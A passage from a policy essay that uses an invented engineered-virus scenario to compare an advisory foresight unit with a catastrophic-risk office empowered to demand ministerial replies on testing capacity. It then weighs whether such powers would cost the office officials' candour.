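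In 2030, staff in the purely advisory unit write four scenarios and a twelve-page paper, which reaches three ministers in September. The health minister marks it "important". The next year's biosecurity strategy cites it, and the health department promises to consider its need for tests. The interior and science ministries each think the other is responsible for suppliers of genetic material. In 2032 the unit moves on to water shortages. In 2036 an engineered virus begins to spread, and the country's laboratories can process 4,000 tests a day. The unit has met the standard of being read and cited, and a later inquiry calls its paper prescient.

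The catastrophic-risk office starts with the same three items. Fast-spreading disease is on its short list, so a staff microbiologist reads the items that week and calls the company. She learns that two competitors have turned away the same customer. The office gives the names to the police and records them in a classified annex.

The office turns the warning into a question for the health department: how many people a day could the country test 30 days after scientists publish the genetic sequence of a new virus? It suggests 100,000. The department, which has 90 days to reply, says existing laboratories would cope. Its reply names the official responsible and goes to parliament.

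The office then runs a ten-day exercise, sending the laboratories 20,000 dummy samples a day. They process 4,000 a day, so the exercise ends with a backlog of 160,000 samples, or 40 days' work. A patient whose swab arrived last would wait nearly six weeks for a result. The health minister, who has already told parliament that all is well, sends a new reply.

The finance ministry bargains the target down to 60,000. The office pays for two years of standby contracts with universities and private laboratories, and from the third year the cost moves into the health department's budget. The interior ministry, faced with the same 90 days, accepts responsibility for checking suppliers. The prime minister has to settle that argument, which takes one meeting.

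An election in 2033 brings in a government that thinks the office is alarmist. Closing it would require a new law, so the government cuts its budget by a third instead. The contracts survive because they now belong to the health department. An exercise in 2035 reaches 45,000 tests a day after 30 days, short of the target. When the virus comes the following year, the country still has a terrible year, but it can test about eleven times as many people as it could have in the advisory version.

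The good outcome in this example is invented, so the example can only show where each addition would matter and where it could fail. The prime minister might have sided with the health minister and cancelled the exercise. The attacker might have used something that tests can't detect. If no virus had come, the standby contracts would have looked like waste in every budget until someone cut them. The office would at least leave better evidence than most real foresight work does. The first reply, the exercise and the changed reply are all dated, so an evaluator could see that the department reversed its position within months.

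### Whether power would cost the office its candour

Foresight staff have a serious objection to requiring ministers to answer an office's findings. Their work depends on officials speaking freely about what might go wrong, which they do because their remarks have no formal consequences. If a remark in a workshop could become a finding that a minister must answer within 90 days, officials would come with a prepared line or send a junior colleague.

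Several of the cases support the arguments against giving the office formal powers. CSF and the flooding team both let departments treat ideas as their own, which a formal finding would make harder. AI companies let the AI Security Institute test their models voluntarily, and might share less with a regulator. Some foresight practitioners told the School of International Futures that there was already a sense of "them and us" between themselves and policy-makers, and a power to demand answers would be unlikely to narrow that gap. If Habegger is right that learning together is half of what foresight contributes, an office with formal powers might lose that half.

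But candour has a poor record of producing preparations, as Britain's shortage of tests and Singapore's dormitories showed in 2020.

Accident investigation suggests that an office can hear candid accounts and still require replies to its recommendations. Pilots and engineers talk to investigators whose recommendations the authorities must answer, partly because the investigators look for causes and leave blame to others. A catastrophic-risk office could make a similar separation between its workshops and its formal findings. Workshop comments would be unattributed, and findings could not quote them. The department would have to answer only the formal findings, which the office would support with evidence gathered elsewhere. The department would also see each draft and could correct its facts. Different staff could run the workshops and the exercises, though in an office of twelve the two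 groups would still talk to each other.

The loss would probably be uneven. Scientists outside government hold much of the knowledge about new pathogens and solar storms, and they have little to fear from a finding. The officials responsible for a plan know whether it exists only on paper, and they would have the most reason to go quiet. An exercise can reveal this without an official having to admit it.

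A government unsure about the duty could try it on two risks for three years and leave the rest of the office advisory. If officials stopped attending workshops on those two subjects, or stopped volunteering problems, the objection would have been right, and the government could drop the duty.
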